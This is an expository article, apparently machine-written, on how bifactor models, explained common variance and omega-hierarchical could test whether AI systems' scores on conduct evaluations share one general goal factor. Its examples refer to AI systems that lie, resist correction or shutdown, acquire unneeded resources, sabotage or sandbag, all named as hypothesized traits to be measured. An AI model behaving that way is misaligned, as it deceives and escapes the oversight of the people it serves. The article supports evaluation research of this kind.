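# Bifactor models and omega-hierarchical as tests for a general goal factor in AI behavior

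## What a general goal factor would be, and how a test battery could show one

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that explain the correlations among many measurements with a few unobserved variables, called factors. Psychologists developed it to study intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single general factor on which every test depends would explain this. In a bifactor model, each test depends on the general factor and also on a narrower factor shared only by tests of the same kind. Omega-hierarchical, which is computed from such a model, is the share of the variance in the total score that comes from the general factor.

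AI researchers have recently applied these tools to AI systems, first to tests of ability and then to tests of conduct. A general factor in tests of conduct is easily interpreted as a single goal that shapes what systems do in every situation and is stronger in some systems than in others. Researchers disagree about how far the statistics support such interpretations.

### From scores to correlations

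Suppose a laboratory gives five AI systems three tests. The first measures how honest a system is when lying would benefit it. The second records how often it accepts correction or shutdown by its overseers. The third records how often it takes money, accounts or computing power that its task does not need.

| System | Honest answers (%) | Accepts oversight (%) | Takes extra resources (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
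| A | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| C | 70 | 80 | 25 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 15 |
| E | 90 | 90 | 10 |

System E does best in every column, and system B does badly throughout. Someone at the laboratory proposes that the whole table can be explained by how strongly each system pursues some goal of its own, such as gaining influence. A system pursuing influence has reason to mislead people, avoid being switched off and collect resources. The general idea is known as instrumental convergence. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of a language model at successive stages of its training, uses the term for unintended intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, resource acquisition, deception and avoiding shutdown, that a system develops in pursuit of its assigned goal.

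A behavioral battery is a set of different tests of conduct, all taken by the same systems. Real batteries are laid out like the toy table, with one row per system and one column per test, but are much wider. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, put 24 systems through 904 scenarios and had a language model grade each response from 1 to 5. They averaged the grades into scores for 37 behaviors, under headings that include honesty, corrigibility (roughly, acceptance of human control) and scheming. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a paper from OpenAI, used 13 of the company's systems and 33 evaluations. Both tables have more columns than rows, the reverse of what psychologists are used to.

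All the columns have to be scored in the same direction before anyone computes a correlation. In the toy table, a high number is good in two columns and bad in the last, so the last should be reversed and renamed "restraint". Jagadeesh and colleagues did this for all 33 evaluations, so that higher always meant better. The choice of direction can decide the result. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) included two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests and one that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Higher is better on all three, but systems that refuse a lot do well on the first two and badly on the third, and the average correlation among the three was −0.18. When the third was reversed, so that a high score meant "strict" on every benchmark, the average rose to 0.78. In a test for a general goal, the direction of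 each column should follow from the hypothesis (more of the goal means more lying, more resistance, more taking) and be fixed before anyone looks at the data. Otherwise it is easy to get positive correlations by choosing which columns to reverse.

The next step is to standardize each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts percentages and five-point grades on one scale. The correlation between two tests is then the average, over systems, of the product of their standardized scores. For honesty and oversight, the five products are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 2, so the correlation is 0.8. The correlations for every pair of tests form a table of tests by tests, called the correlation matrix.

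| | Honesty | Oversight | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Oversight | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Restraint | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

The systems themselves have now dropped out, and everything that follows depends only on this matrix. (Five systems are far too few, by the way. Two unrelated tests would produce a correlation as large as 0.8, in one direction or the other, about one time in ten.)

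A test battery has a positive manifold when every test in it correlates positively with every other. Psychologists treat this as the first indication of a general factor, but the correlations can be any size above zero. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a positive manifold across six benchmarks of language-model ability, where the correlation between a coding benchmark and a hard general-knowledge benchmark is 0.04.

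### The one-factor equation

The proposal that one goal explains all the scores can be written as an equation. Let x₁ be a system's standardized score on test 1, and let G be its position on the general factor, also standardized. Nobody observes G. The one-factor model has

x₁ = λ₁G + u₁

and the same for every other test, with its own λ and its own u. The number λ₁ is the test's loading: how strongly the test depends on the factor. Since both x₁ and G are standardized, it is also the correlation between them. The term u₁ is whatever moves this test and no other.

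Since G and u₁ are uncorrelated, the variance of x₁, which is 1, is the sum of λ₁² and the variance of u₁. The first term is the test's communality, the share of its variance due to the common factor. The second is its unique variance. Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in the teaching article *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, divide unique variance further into a specific part, which is systematic but found only in that test, and random measurement error. For example, a quirk in the wording of one honesty test contributes to the specific part, and an erratic grader contributes to the error.

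The correlation between two tests now follows in a few lines:

r₁₂ = average of x₁x₂

= average of (λ₁G + u₁)(λ₂G + u₂)

= λ₁λ₂ × average of G² + λ₁ × average of Gu₂ + λ₂ × average of Gu₁ + average of u₁u₂

= λ₁λ₂

The average of G² is 1 because G is standardized. The other three averages are 0 because, in the one-factor model, the unique parts are uncorrelated with G and with one another. So the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two tests that both load 0.9 correlate at 0.81, and two that both load 0.3 correlate at only 0.09, even though the same factor influences both pairs.

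The rule can also be used to calculate the loadings from the correlations. In the toy matrix, the product of the honesty and oversight loadings must be 0.8, and the product of either one with the restraint loading must be 0.7. Multiplying honesty's two correlations and dividing by the correlation between oversight and restraint gives the square of the honesty loading, 0.8 × 0.7 / 0.7 = 0.8. The loadings are then about 0.89 for honesty, 0.89 for oversight and 0.78 for restraint, with communalities of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.61.

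That fit does not support the goal hypothesis, because the one-factor model has three loadings to fit three correlations and can therefore fit nearly any three positive ones. With a fourth test, the model has only four loadings to fit six correlations. It then requires the products r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ to be equal, because each is λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄, and real data can violate this requirement. With 37 tests, the model has to reproduce 666 correlations with 37 loadings.

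The documentation for the statistical package SAS states the same requirement in terms of partial correlations, which must all be zero among the tests once the common factors are removed. In the laboratory's case, among systems in which the supposed goal is equally strong, a system's honesty should not help predict whether it accepts oversight. If two honesty tests are still correlated among such systems, something besides the general factor links them, and the bifactor model accounts for that link with its narrower factors.

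The equation also assumes that scores change linearly with G, which is doubtful for tendencies, as opposed to abilities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that too little or too much of a tendency can harm performance, and they model success as likely only inside an "ideal band". For example, a system that defers to nobody fails a test of oversight, and a system that defers to anyone who claims to be its overseer may fail too. If scores peak in the middle of G's range and fall off evenly on both sides, a test's correlation with G can be zero even though G completely determines the score.

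### Principal components are something else

Most AI studies that look for a general factor in conduct use principal component analysis (PCA) instead of fitting the one-factor equation. PCA finds the weighted sum of the observed scores that varies most across systems. That sum is the first principal component, and the percentage of the total variance it captures is the first-component share. The component is calculated from the scores and implies nothing about their cause, whereas factor analysis treats the factor as the cause of the scores.

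Factor analysis also sets aside the variance unique to each test and tries to reproduce only what the tests share. PCA does not separate the two, so its components mix common and unique variance, including random error, as Preacher and MacCallum point out. They recommend PCA for condensing many scores into a few, and factor analysis for finding constructs that explain why the scores correlate.

The Personality Project's textbook chapter *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* gives an example with a known answer. It starts with six tests whose loadings on a single factor are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and calculates the correlations between them, which range from 0.72 to 0.20. Factor analysis of the correlation matrix recovers the six loadings exactly, and the factor accounts for 45 percent of the total variance. PCA gives loadings of 0.88, 0.83, 0.77, 0.69, 0.60 and 0.50, and the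 first component accounts for 52 percent. PCA overstates the loadings of the weak tests because the component also includes some of their unique variance.

How much this matters depends on the size of the battery. de Winter and Dodou (2016), in *Common Factor Analysis versus Principal Component Analysis*, give a formula for the simplest case, where p tests all have the same loading λ on one factor:

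component loading = √(λ² + (1 − λ²)/p)

If every test has a factor loading of 0.5, the component loading is 0.71 with three tests and 0.52 with thirty, so PCA and factor analysis give nearly the same loadings in a large battery. This supports defenders of PCA. De Winter and Dodou quote Arthur Jensen, a psychologist known for his work on general intelligence, who often ran both analyses on the same data and never found "more than an iota of difference".

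The first-component share is harder to defend as a measure of a general factor because it changes with the number of tests. In this simple case it equals the square of the component loading, which is 50 percent with three tests and 27.5 percent with thirty. Yet both batteries have the same factor and the same factor loadings, and in both the single factor accounts for everything the tests have in common. A reader who saw only the percentages would conclude that the small battery had a strong general factor and the large one a weak one.

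A first component with a sizeable share of the variance doesn't prove that there is a factor either, because some weighted sum of the scores always varies most, even in noise. To measure the share that noise alone can produce, Jagadeesh and colleagues shuffled each evaluation's scores among their 13 systems 10,000 times, which destroys any real link between evaluations. The first component still took between 15.3 and 20.8 percent of the variance in 95 percent of the shuffles, against 28.2 percent in the real table. Parallel analysis, a more common check, similarly keeps a component or factor only if it is larger than its counterpart in random data of the same size.

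Labels in the AI literature don't reliably indicate which method was used. Petrova and Burden call their analysis factor analysis, but they ran PCA. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a true factor method on 156 systems and ten ability benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used one, on 134 systems and eight safety benchmarks, and they show that the choice of method can change the number of factors found. Parallel analysis matched to their factor method kept three factors, while the PCA version kept two.

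### From one goal to a dominant factor

The argument that links goals to these statistics has three steps.

1. One goal shapes conduct in many different tests, and systems differ in how strongly they hold it.
2. Scores on those tests therefore vary together across systems.
3. A factor analysis of the scores therefore finds a general factor that dominates the rest.

A test battery can show a general goal factor only if the systems differ in how strongly they hold the goal. If they all held it equally strongly, G would be the same for every row of the table and could produce no correlations, however thoroughly the goal governed each system.

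Jagadeesh and colleagues make nearly the same argument about broad traits rather than a single goal. If beneficial behavior depends on a system's broad traits and not on separate responses to each task, then scores on diverse alignment evaluations should correlate positively across systems. Psychologists have reasoned this way for more than a century. Charles Spearman developed factor analysis in 1904 to study general intelligence as a single common factor, and Louis Thurstone and others later extended the method to several factors. In the 2010s, researchers applied the same reasoning to psychopathology, where symptoms of different disorders also tend to occur together.

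A general goal factor is a general factor, G, interpreted as measuring the strength of one goal. It differs from goal-directedness, which is how fully a system uses its abilities to pursue whatever goal it has been given, so two equally goal-directed systems could have opposite goals. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found goal-directedness to be fairly consistent across tasks and distinct from task performance.

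Inferring a goal from the factor means running the three steps backward, which is valid only if nothing else would produce the same factor. General ability is the obvious alternative explanation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than the absence of a goal. The last step also has a gap, because the one-factor model contains no other factors for the general factor to dominate.

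## Four factor models and how they relate

To supply the missing factors, researchers mostly use the correlated-factors, higher-order or bifactor model. Each adds a factor for every kind of test, but they differ in whether they include a general factor and how it relates to the narrower ones. The choice matters for the goal hypothesis because the same correlations can look like one goal in one model and several separate traits in another.

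Suppose the laboratory's battery grows to nine tests, three each for honesty, accepting oversight and restraint in acquiring resources. Nine tests have 36 correlations. A factor model derives all 36 from a smaller set of numbers, and its degrees of freedom are 36 minus the size of that set. The more degrees of freedom a model has, the more ways real data can contradict it.

### The equations

For test i, the one-factor equation is

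xᵢ = λᵢG + uᵢ

Two tests correlate at λᵢλⱼ, and nine loadings have to reproduce all 36 correlations, which leaves 27 degrees of freedom.

The correlated-factors model has no G. It has one factor for each kind of test: F₁ for honesty, F₂ for oversight and F₃ for resources. For an honesty test,

xᵢ = λᵢF₁ + uᵢ

Two honesty tests still correlate at λᵢλⱼ. An honesty test and an oversight test correlate at λᵢφ₁₂λⱼ, where φ₁₂ is the correlation between F₁ and F₂. The model does not explain why honest systems also tend to accept oversight. It estimates nine loadings and three factor correlations, so it has 24 degrees of freedom.

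The higher-order model offers an explanation for those three correlations. It keeps the equation for the tests and adds one for each group-level factor:

F₁ = γ₁G + d₁

Here γ₁ is the second-order loading, which measures how strongly the honesty factor depends on G, and d₁ is the part of the honesty factor that is unrelated to G. Since F₁ has variance 1, d₁ has variance 1 − γ₁². The correlation between F₁ and F₂ is γ₁γ₂, just as the correlation between two tests in the one-factor model is the product of their loadings. If G is a goal, it makes a system more or less honest in general, and this general honesty affects its score on each honesty test. Three second-order loadings replace the three factor correlations, so the model again has 24 degrees of freedom.

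In the bifactor model, G affects every test directly, and so does a group factor:

xᵢ = aᵢG + bᵢS₁ + uᵢ

The group factor S₁ is what the honesty tests share apart from G. All the factors are uncorrelated, so two honesty tests correlate at aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ, while an honesty test and an oversight test correlate at aᵢaⱼ alone. G must therefore account for every correlation between different kinds of test. The nine tests have 36 correlations and the bifactor model has 18 loadings, two per test, which leaves 18 degrees of freedom.

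| Factor model | Correlation within a group | Correlation between groups | Numbers to estimate | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-factor | λᵢλⱼ | λᵢλⱼ | 9 loadings | 27 |
| Correlated-factors | λᵢλⱼ | λᵢφ₁₂λⱼ | 9 loadings, 3 factor correlations | 24 |
| Higher-order | λᵢλⱼ | λᵢγ₁γ₂λⱼ | 9 loadings, 3 second-order loadings | 24 |
| Bifactor | aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ | aᵢaⱼ | 18 loadings | 18 |

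Software often reports larger counts on both sides because it includes the nine test variances and the nine unique variances, but the degrees of freedom are the same.

### Why psychologists neglected the bifactor model

Spearman's theory did not allow for factors shared by only some of the tests. Thurstone's multiple-factor model, proposed in 1931, and Karl Holzinger and Frances Swineford's bifactor model, published in 1937, extended the theory to include them. Thurstone's model became more popular. According to Liao (2018), in *Several Issues Concerning the Use of Bifactor Model in Understanding Dimensionality*, this was because many psychologists of the time denied that a general factor existed, and because Thurstone's solutions looked easy to interpret, with each test belonging to few factors.

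Thurstone reported in 1938 that he found no general factor in his data. Spearman reanalyzed the data and replied that a general factor did appear partway through Thurstone's calculations, but disappeared when Thurstone rotated the factors. Thurstone answered that averaging any set of correlated tests will produce such a factor, and that it may reflect nothing more than the arbitrary choice of tests. The same objection applies to a battery of alignment tests.

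The bifactor model came back into use in the 2000s, which Liao credits to two papers, by Chen, West and Sousa (2006) and by Reise, Morizot and Hays (2007). By 2020, when Fang, Guo and colleagues published *Identifiability of Bifactor Models*, researchers had applied the model to hundreds of cognitive and psychological assessments, including psychiatric screening and exams in which several questions refer to one reading passage.

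### The Schmid–Leiman transformation

John Schmid and John Leiman showed in 1957 how to rewrite a higher-order model as a bifactor model. In the nine-test example, let each test load 0.8 on its group-level factor, and let the second-order loadings be 0.9 for honesty, 0.7 for oversight and 0.5 for resources. The supposed goal is then strongly related to honesty and fairly weakly related to taking resources.

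For an honesty test, the two equations are

x = 0.8F₁ + u

F₁ = 0.9G + d₁

Substituting the second into the first gives

x = 0.8 × 0.9G + 0.8d₁ + u

= 0.72G + 0.8d₁ + u

The general loading is therefore 0.72. The remaining step is to put d₁ on the standard scale. Its variance is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so its standard deviation is 0.436, and d₁ is 0.436 times a standardized group factor S₁. The group loading is 0.8 × 0.436 = 0.35:

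x = 0.72G + 0.35S₁ + u

The same arithmetic for the other two groups gives this table.

| Tests | Second-order loading | General loading | Group loading | Unique variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (3) | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Oversight (3) | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Resources (3) | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

The squares of the general and group loadings add up to 0.64 in every row, the square of the original loading of 0.8. The transformation divides each test's communality between the general factor and the group factor and leaves the unique variance unchanged. Omega-hierarchical and explained common variance both start from a table like this one.

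The correlations don't change either. Two honesty tests still correlate at 0.72² + 0.35² = 0.64. The correlations between groups are 0.72 × 0.56 = 0.40 for honesty and oversight, 0.29 for honesty and resources, and 0.22 for oversight and resources. A one-factor model can't reproduce these correlations because, for two honesty tests and two oversight tests, the product of the two within-group correlations (0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41) would have to equal the product of two between-group correlations (0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16).

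### The proportionality constraint

In the table, all three honesty tests have the same general loading and the same group loading, but only because they all began with a loading of 0.8. Suppose that one of them had a loading of 0.6 instead. Its general loading would be 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and its group loading 0.6 × 0.436 = 0.26. Both numbers are smaller, but the ratio between them is still 2.06. In general,

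aᵢ / bᵢ = λᵢγ₁ / (λᵢ√(1 − γ₁²)) = γ₁ / √(1 − γ₁²)

A higher-order model requires every test in a group to have the same ratio of general to group loading, because the test's own loading cancels out of the ratio. This is called the proportionality constraint. The ratio is 2.06 for honesty, 0.98 for oversight and 0.58 for resources.

A bifactor model has no such restriction, and some batteries could need that freedom. For example, a battery might include an honesty test in which a successful lie gives the system extra computing power. A goal of gaining influence might affect this test more directly than it affects the other two, giving it a general loading of 0.78 and a group loading of 0.18. Its communality would still be about 0.64, but the ratio of general to group loading would be 4.3. In a higher-order model, the goal can affect the test only through general honesty, so no choice of loadings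 gives this test a ratio of 4.3 while the other two stay at 2.06.

In *On the Relationship between the Higher-Order Factor Model and the Hierarchical Factor*, Yung, Thissen and McLeod (1999) proved the general relationship between higher-order models and hierarchical factor models, of which the bifactor model is the simplest. The Schmid–Leiman transformation always produces a constrained hierarchical solution. Any unconstrained hierarchical model is equivalent to a higher-order model with extra direct paths from the higher-order factor to the tests. Without those paths, the higher-order model is nested in the bifactor model, meaning it is a special case of it.

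The same result follows from counting degrees of freedom. Requiring equal ratios across a group's three tests imposes two restrictions, so three groups impose six, which is the difference between 24 and 18 degrees of freedom.

SAS's *The CALIS Procedure* demonstrates this on nine of Thurstone's ability tests, also in three groups of three, with a sample of 213. Chi-square, which is larger when the implied and observed correlations match less well, is 38.20 for the higher-order model and 24.22 for the bifactor model. Adding the six proportionality constraints to the bifactor model raises its chi-square to the same 38.20, with 24 degrees of freedom, and the estimated loadings are exactly those that the Schmid–Leiman transformation gives.

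The example also shows which tests the constraint distorts. In the free bifactor model, Letter Series has a general loading of 0.57 and a group loading of 0.73 (ignoring sign), while Pedigrees, in the same group, has 0.66 and 0.25. The ratios of general to group loading are 0.8 and 2.7, and the constraint forces both to 1.4. The case for the six extra loadings is borderline here. The bifactor model fits better by a chi-square difference of 13.98 on 6 degrees of freedom (p = 0.030), which is significant at the 5 percent level but not at the 1 percent level. A bifactor model can reproduce any higher-order solution, so its chi-square is never worse. This is one reason fit indices tend to favor it.

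### With three groups, a general factor costs nothing

The nine-test example has correlations of 0.63, 0.45 and 0.35 between its group-level factors, which are the products of the second-order loadings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Someone who had fitted only the correlated-factors model would have the three correlations and no second-order loadings. But the calculation that gave the loadings of three tests also gives these:

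γ₁² = φ₁₂φ₁₃ / φ₂₃ = 0.63 × 0.45 / 0.35 = 0.81

So γ₁ is 0.9, and the others follow. The calculation works for almost any three positive correlations, so with three groups the higher-order model fits the data exactly as well as the correlated-factors model. A laboratory with this battery therefore can't use fit to decide whether one goal lies behind the three traits or they are related for some other reason, such as honesty training also making systems more willing to accept correction.

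The higher-order model fits worse for some patterns of correlations. For example, if honesty correlated at 0.8 with both other factors, and those two correlated at only 0.5 with each other, the formula would give γ₁² = 1.28, which is impossible for a squared correlation. But such a pattern is a weak safeguard, and many batteries won't produce it.

When a bifactor model fits three groups of tests better than the correlated-factors model does, the improvement usually comes from dropping the proportionality constraint, not from adding a general factor. A higher-order model also has a general factor, but with three groups it fits only as well as the correlated-factors model.

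A fourth group changes this. Suppose the laboratory adds three tests of sabotage, giving twelve tests and 66 correlations. The four group-level factors now have six correlations, which the higher-order model must explain with only four second-order loadings. The degrees of freedom are 48 for the correlated-factors model, 50 for the higher-order model and 42 for the bifactor model. If honesty and oversight correlated at 0.6, resources and sabotage also at 0.6, and every other pair of factors at 0.1, no single higher-order factor could produce the pattern. The bifactor model couldn't either, despite its 24 loadings, because it too has only one source of correlation between groups. A battery therefore generally needs at least four groups before its results can count against a general factor.

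### What the data must contain to fix the loadings

A factor model is identified when only one set of loadings (apart from reversing the sign of a factor) can produce a given correlation matrix. If several sets can, the software may still report one of them, and the reader cannot tell that another would fit equally well.

A bifactor model can have degrees of freedom to spare and still not be identified. The honesty and oversight tests from the example, taken alone, make six tests with 15 correlations and 12 bifactor loadings. The transformation gives general loadings of 0.72 for honesty and 0.56 for oversight. Multiplying the honesty general loadings by 1.1 and dividing the oversight ones by 1.1 gives 0.79 and 0.51. The product is still 0.40, so the correlations between the two groups don't change. The correlations within each group also stay the same if the group loadings change from 0.35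 to 0.11 for honesty and from 0.57 to 0.62 for oversight. Both solutions fit perfectly, but the general factor accounts for 81 percent of what the honesty tests have in common in the original solution and 98 percent in the altered one.

The resource tests remove the ambiguity. If the honesty loadings rise by a tenth, the oversight and resource loadings must both fall by a tenth, and the model then predicts too small a correlation between oversight and resources.

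Each group also needs at least three tests to determine its group loadings. If there are only two honesty tests, their correlations with tests in other groups determine their general loadings, and the rest of the correlation between them, 0.12, is the product of their group loadings. That product could come from two loadings of about 0.35 or from loadings of 0.6 and 0.2. A third test adds two more products, which is enough to determine all three group loadings.

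Fang and colleagues turned these observations into an exact theorem. The standard bifactor model is identified if and only if every group has at least three tests with nonzero group loadings and one of two further conditions holds:

- At least three groups contain a test that depends on the general factor.
- Exactly two groups do, and one of them splits into two sets of tests, in each of which the general and group loadings are not proportional.

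The two-group condition requires at least four tests in one group, so the smallest battery that can identify a bifactor model has seven tests. A two-group bifactor model is also unusable whenever the higher-order model is true, because all the loadings are then proportional and the condition fails.

Some researchers relax the bifactor model by letting the group factors correlate with each other, though not with G. Fang and colleagues show that this version can be identified only if at least two groups have general and group loadings that are not proportional. The nine-test example has no such groups. A model with every general loading set to zero and group factors that correlate at 0.63, 0.45 and 0.35 produces exactly the same correlation matrix, so a general factor and a set of correlated traits fit the data equally well.

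### Finding the groups from the data

The models so far require the analyst to know which tests belong together, which may be unrealistic for AI systems. Two tests with "honesty" in their names may have little in common, and a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) could plausibly go with honesty, oversight or neither. Exploratory methods try to find the groups from the correlations between the tests.

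A correlation matrix determines factor loadings only up to a rotation. Suppose one test has loadings of 0.8 and 0 on two uncorrelated factors, and another has 0 and 0.8. Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the loadings to 0.57 and 0.57 for one test and −0.57 and 0.57 for the other. The correlation between the two tests is zero either way. An analyst therefore needs a rule for choosing a rotation, and that rule determines what the factors look like. Spearman objected that Thurstone's rule had rotated the general factor away.

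The oldest exploratory way to get a bifactor solution is to run a factor analysis with correlated factors, factor-analyze the correlations between those factors, and apply the Schmid–Leiman transformation. The resulting solution satisfies the proportionality constraint whether or not the data do. Qiao, Chen and Ying (2025), in *Exploratory Hierarchical Factor Analysis with an Application to Psychological Measurement*, call the procedure flawed and likely to fail. They also note that the analyst must choose a rotation and a number of factors at each stage.

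Jennrich and Bentler, in *Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis*, instead designed a rotation rule for the purpose. They seek a rotation in which each test loads on a single group factor, but they exempt the first factor. Every test can therefore load on the first factor, which becomes the general factor. Qiao, Chen and Ying (2024), in *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis*, point out that the rotated loadings are rarely exactly zero, and that rounding the small ones to zero doesn't always leave each test in a single group.

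A third option, target rotation, rotates the factors toward a pattern the analyst specifies. Liao compared it with the other two on 24 questionnaire items about how people see themselves physically, and the results differed. With the Jennrich–Bentler method, one group factor had loadings below 0.30 on three of its six items. Target rotation with correlated factors gave a weak general factor, with seven of its 24 loadings below 0.40. On a second dataset, about mathematics and science ability, Liao found an extra factor that loaded on every item, negatively on half of them.

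Qiao and colleagues' 2024 method avoids rotation. It requires that, for every test, the product of its loadings on any two group factors be zero, which is the same as saying that the test has at most one nonzero group loading. The computer then searches for the best-fitting loadings under that rule. Their 2025 paper extends the idea to factors within factors by a "divide-and-conquer" procedure:

1. Put a general factor on all the tests.
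2. Compare solutions in which it has no narrower factors beneath it, or two, or three, and so on, with a penalty for each extra loading.
3. Repeat the comparison inside each group found, and stop when no group divides further.

In simulations with 36 or 54 tests, 500 or 2,000 observations and ten factors, the procedure recovered the entire structure in 86 to 99 percent of runs. These samples are far larger than any table of AI systems. The procedure's fit function also takes the logarithm of the determinant of the correlation matrix. That determinant is zero when there are more tests than systems, as in Petrova and Burden's table and OpenAI's, so the function is undefined for both.

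Even with plenty of systems, this procedure couldn't show whether a general factor exists, because its first step puts one in the model. Every option includes that factor, even the one with no narrower factors, which is the one-factor model. The simulated data also had a general factor, with substantial loadings on every test, so the recovery rates don't show how the procedure behaves when there isn't one. When Qiao and colleagues applied it to 24 personality items answered by 1,655 people, two of the modesty items had loadings of −0.09 and 0.06 on the first factor, which they still interpreted as general agreeableness.

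Bifactor rotation and the Schmid–Leiman transformation always produce a general factor. Small loadings on that factor show that it is weak, but large loadings are harder to interpret, because correlated traits with no common cause would also produce them. Testing for a general factor therefore also requires fitting the correlated-factors model, which has no general factor, to a battery with at least four kinds of test.

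## Omega-hierarchical, explained common variance and related measures

A bifactor model of a battery with 37 tests has 74 loadings, so it is hard to tell by eye whether the general ones dominate. Several statistics each summarize the loadings in one number. *Evaluating bifactor models* (Rodriguez, Reise and Haviland, 2016) reviewed them because researchers who fitted bifactor models usually reported model fit but not these statistics. The statistics measure different things, and two of them can give opposite impressions of the same battery.

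The calculations below use the nine-test example. The general loadings are 0.72 for honesty, 0.56 for oversight and 0.40 for resources, and the group loadings are 0.35, 0.57 and 0.69 in the same order. Every test has a unique variance of 0.36.

### Omega-total and omega-hierarchical

Suppose the laboratory adds up each system's nine standardized scores, with the resource tests scored as restraint, and treats the total as an overall alignment score. Under the bifactor model, this total contains G multiplied by the sum of all nine general loadings, and each group factor multiplied by the sum of its own three group loadings. The factors are uncorrelated, so the variance of the total is the sum of the squares of these multipliers, plus the nine unique variances.

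| Source | Sum of loadings | Variance contributed | Share of total score's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| General factor | 5.04 | 25.40 | 0.69 |
| Honesty group factor | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.03 |
| Oversight group factor | 1.71 | 2.94 | 0.08 |
| Resources group factor | 2.08 | 4.32 | 0.12 |
| Unique parts of the nine tests | | 3.24 | 0.09 |

The variance of the total score is 36.99. Omega-total is the share that comes from all the factors together:

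omega-total = (36.99 − 3.24) / 36.99 = 0.91

Omega-hierarchical is the share that comes from the general factor alone:

omega-hierarchical = (sum of general loadings)² / variance of total score = 25.40 / 36.99 = 0.69

Omega-total is the share of variance in the total score that comes from factors shared by some or all of the tests, rather than from noise or quirks of individual tests. Omega-hierarchical is the share that comes from G, the one factor shared by all of them. Omega-hierarchical equals the squared correlation between the total score and G, so the alignment score in the example correlates with G at 0.83.

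When omega-total is high and omega-hierarchical is low, the total score is reliable but hard to interpret. Zinbarg, Yovel and colleagues point out in *Estimating Generalizability to a Latent Variable* (2006) that people with very different profiles can then get the same total, and that nobody can tell which facet explains the total's relationship with another variable. In the laboratory's case, an honest system that takes resources freely could get the same alignment score as a dishonest one that takes none. Zinbarg and colleagues recommend reporting a separate score for each facet in such cases.

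Omega-hierarchical-subscale shows whether those separate scores would contain much that the general factor doesn't already explain. It applies the same calculation to the total of one group's tests, with the group factor in the numerator. For honesty, the general factor contributes (3 × 0.72)² = 4.67 to the variance of the three-test total, the group factor contributes 1.09 and the unique parts contribute 1.08:

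omega-hierarchical-subscale = 1.09 / (4.67 + 1.09 + 1.08) = 0.16

The subscale's own share is 0.43 for oversight and 0.63 for resources. An honesty total therefore mostly measures G, while a resources total mostly measures something specific to resources. Dominguez-Lara and Rodriguez (2017), in *Índices estadísticos de modelos bifactor*, cite 0.30 as the minimum for a subscale's own share to be substantial, and only honesty falls below it.

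### Explained common variance

Explained common variance (ECV) leaves the total score aside and asks how the factors divide up what the tests share. It squares each loading before adding:

ECV = sum of aᵢ² / (sum of aᵢ² + sum of bᵢ²)

In the example, the squared general loadings add up to 2.98 and all the squared loadings to 5.76, so ECV is 0.52. The general factor accounts for only slightly more than half of the tests' common variance.

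The same ratio for a single test, often called I-ECV, is 0.81 for the honesty tests, 0.49 for oversight and 0.25 for resources. The overall figure of 0.52 is the average of these very different values, and if G is a goal, it shows up mostly in the honesty tests.

### Why the two statistics disagree

The general factor in the example accounts for 33 percent of the variance of the nine tests, 52 percent of their common variance and 69 percent of the variance of the total score. The first figure is lower than the second because its denominator includes unique variance, as the denominator of the first-component share does. The third is higher than the second because adding the scores together increases the general factor's share of the variance, since it contributes to all nine tests while each group factor contributes to only some of them and each test's unique variance to only one.

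When the laboratory adds up nine test scores, G affects all nine in the same direction, so its contributions accumulate. Each group factor accumulates over only three tests, and the three group factors are unrelated, so they partly cancel. The unique parts don't accumulate at all. Adding scores therefore amplifies whatever affects every test, even if it is a modest part of each score.

The correlation matrix makes the same point. The variance of the total score is the sum of all 81 entries in the matrix, counting each pair of tests twice. Of the 36 pairs, 9 lie within a group and 27 lie between groups. The between-group correlations come from G alone, and the fraction of pairs of this kind is the percentage of uncontaminated correlations (PUC):

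PUC = pairs of tests from different groups / all pairs of tests = 27 / 36 = 0.75

PUC depends only on how many tests there are and how the analyst groups them. A laboratory could calculate it before running a single test, and it would be 0.75 even if the three kinds of conduct had nothing to do with each other. A high PUC is therefore no evidence of a general factor. It tells the analyst how much of the correlation matrix bears on G alone. (Definitions in the literature sometimes go wrong here. O’Connor (2026), in *Coefficient descriptions*, the documentation for a statistical package, in one sentence defines PUC as the fraction of pairs from the same group, which would be 0.25 in the example.)

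ECV can also be high when omega-hierarchical is low. If three tests each load 0.4 on one factor and there are no group factors, ECV is 1, because the single factor explains everything the tests share. Omega-hierarchical is 1.44 / 3.96 = 0.36, because most of the variance in the total score is noise. ECV measures how close a battery is to having one factor, and omega-hierarchical measures how well the total score captures that factor, so neither can replace the other.

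### Longer batteries raise omega-hierarchical

Reise, Scheines and colleagues (2013), in *Multidimensionality and Structural Coefficient Bias in Structural Equation Modeling*, calculated both statistics for batteries of different sizes. These are their results when every general loading and every group loading is 0.5:

| Battery | PUC | ECV | Omega-hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 groups of 3 tests | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
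| 3 groups of 6 tests | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
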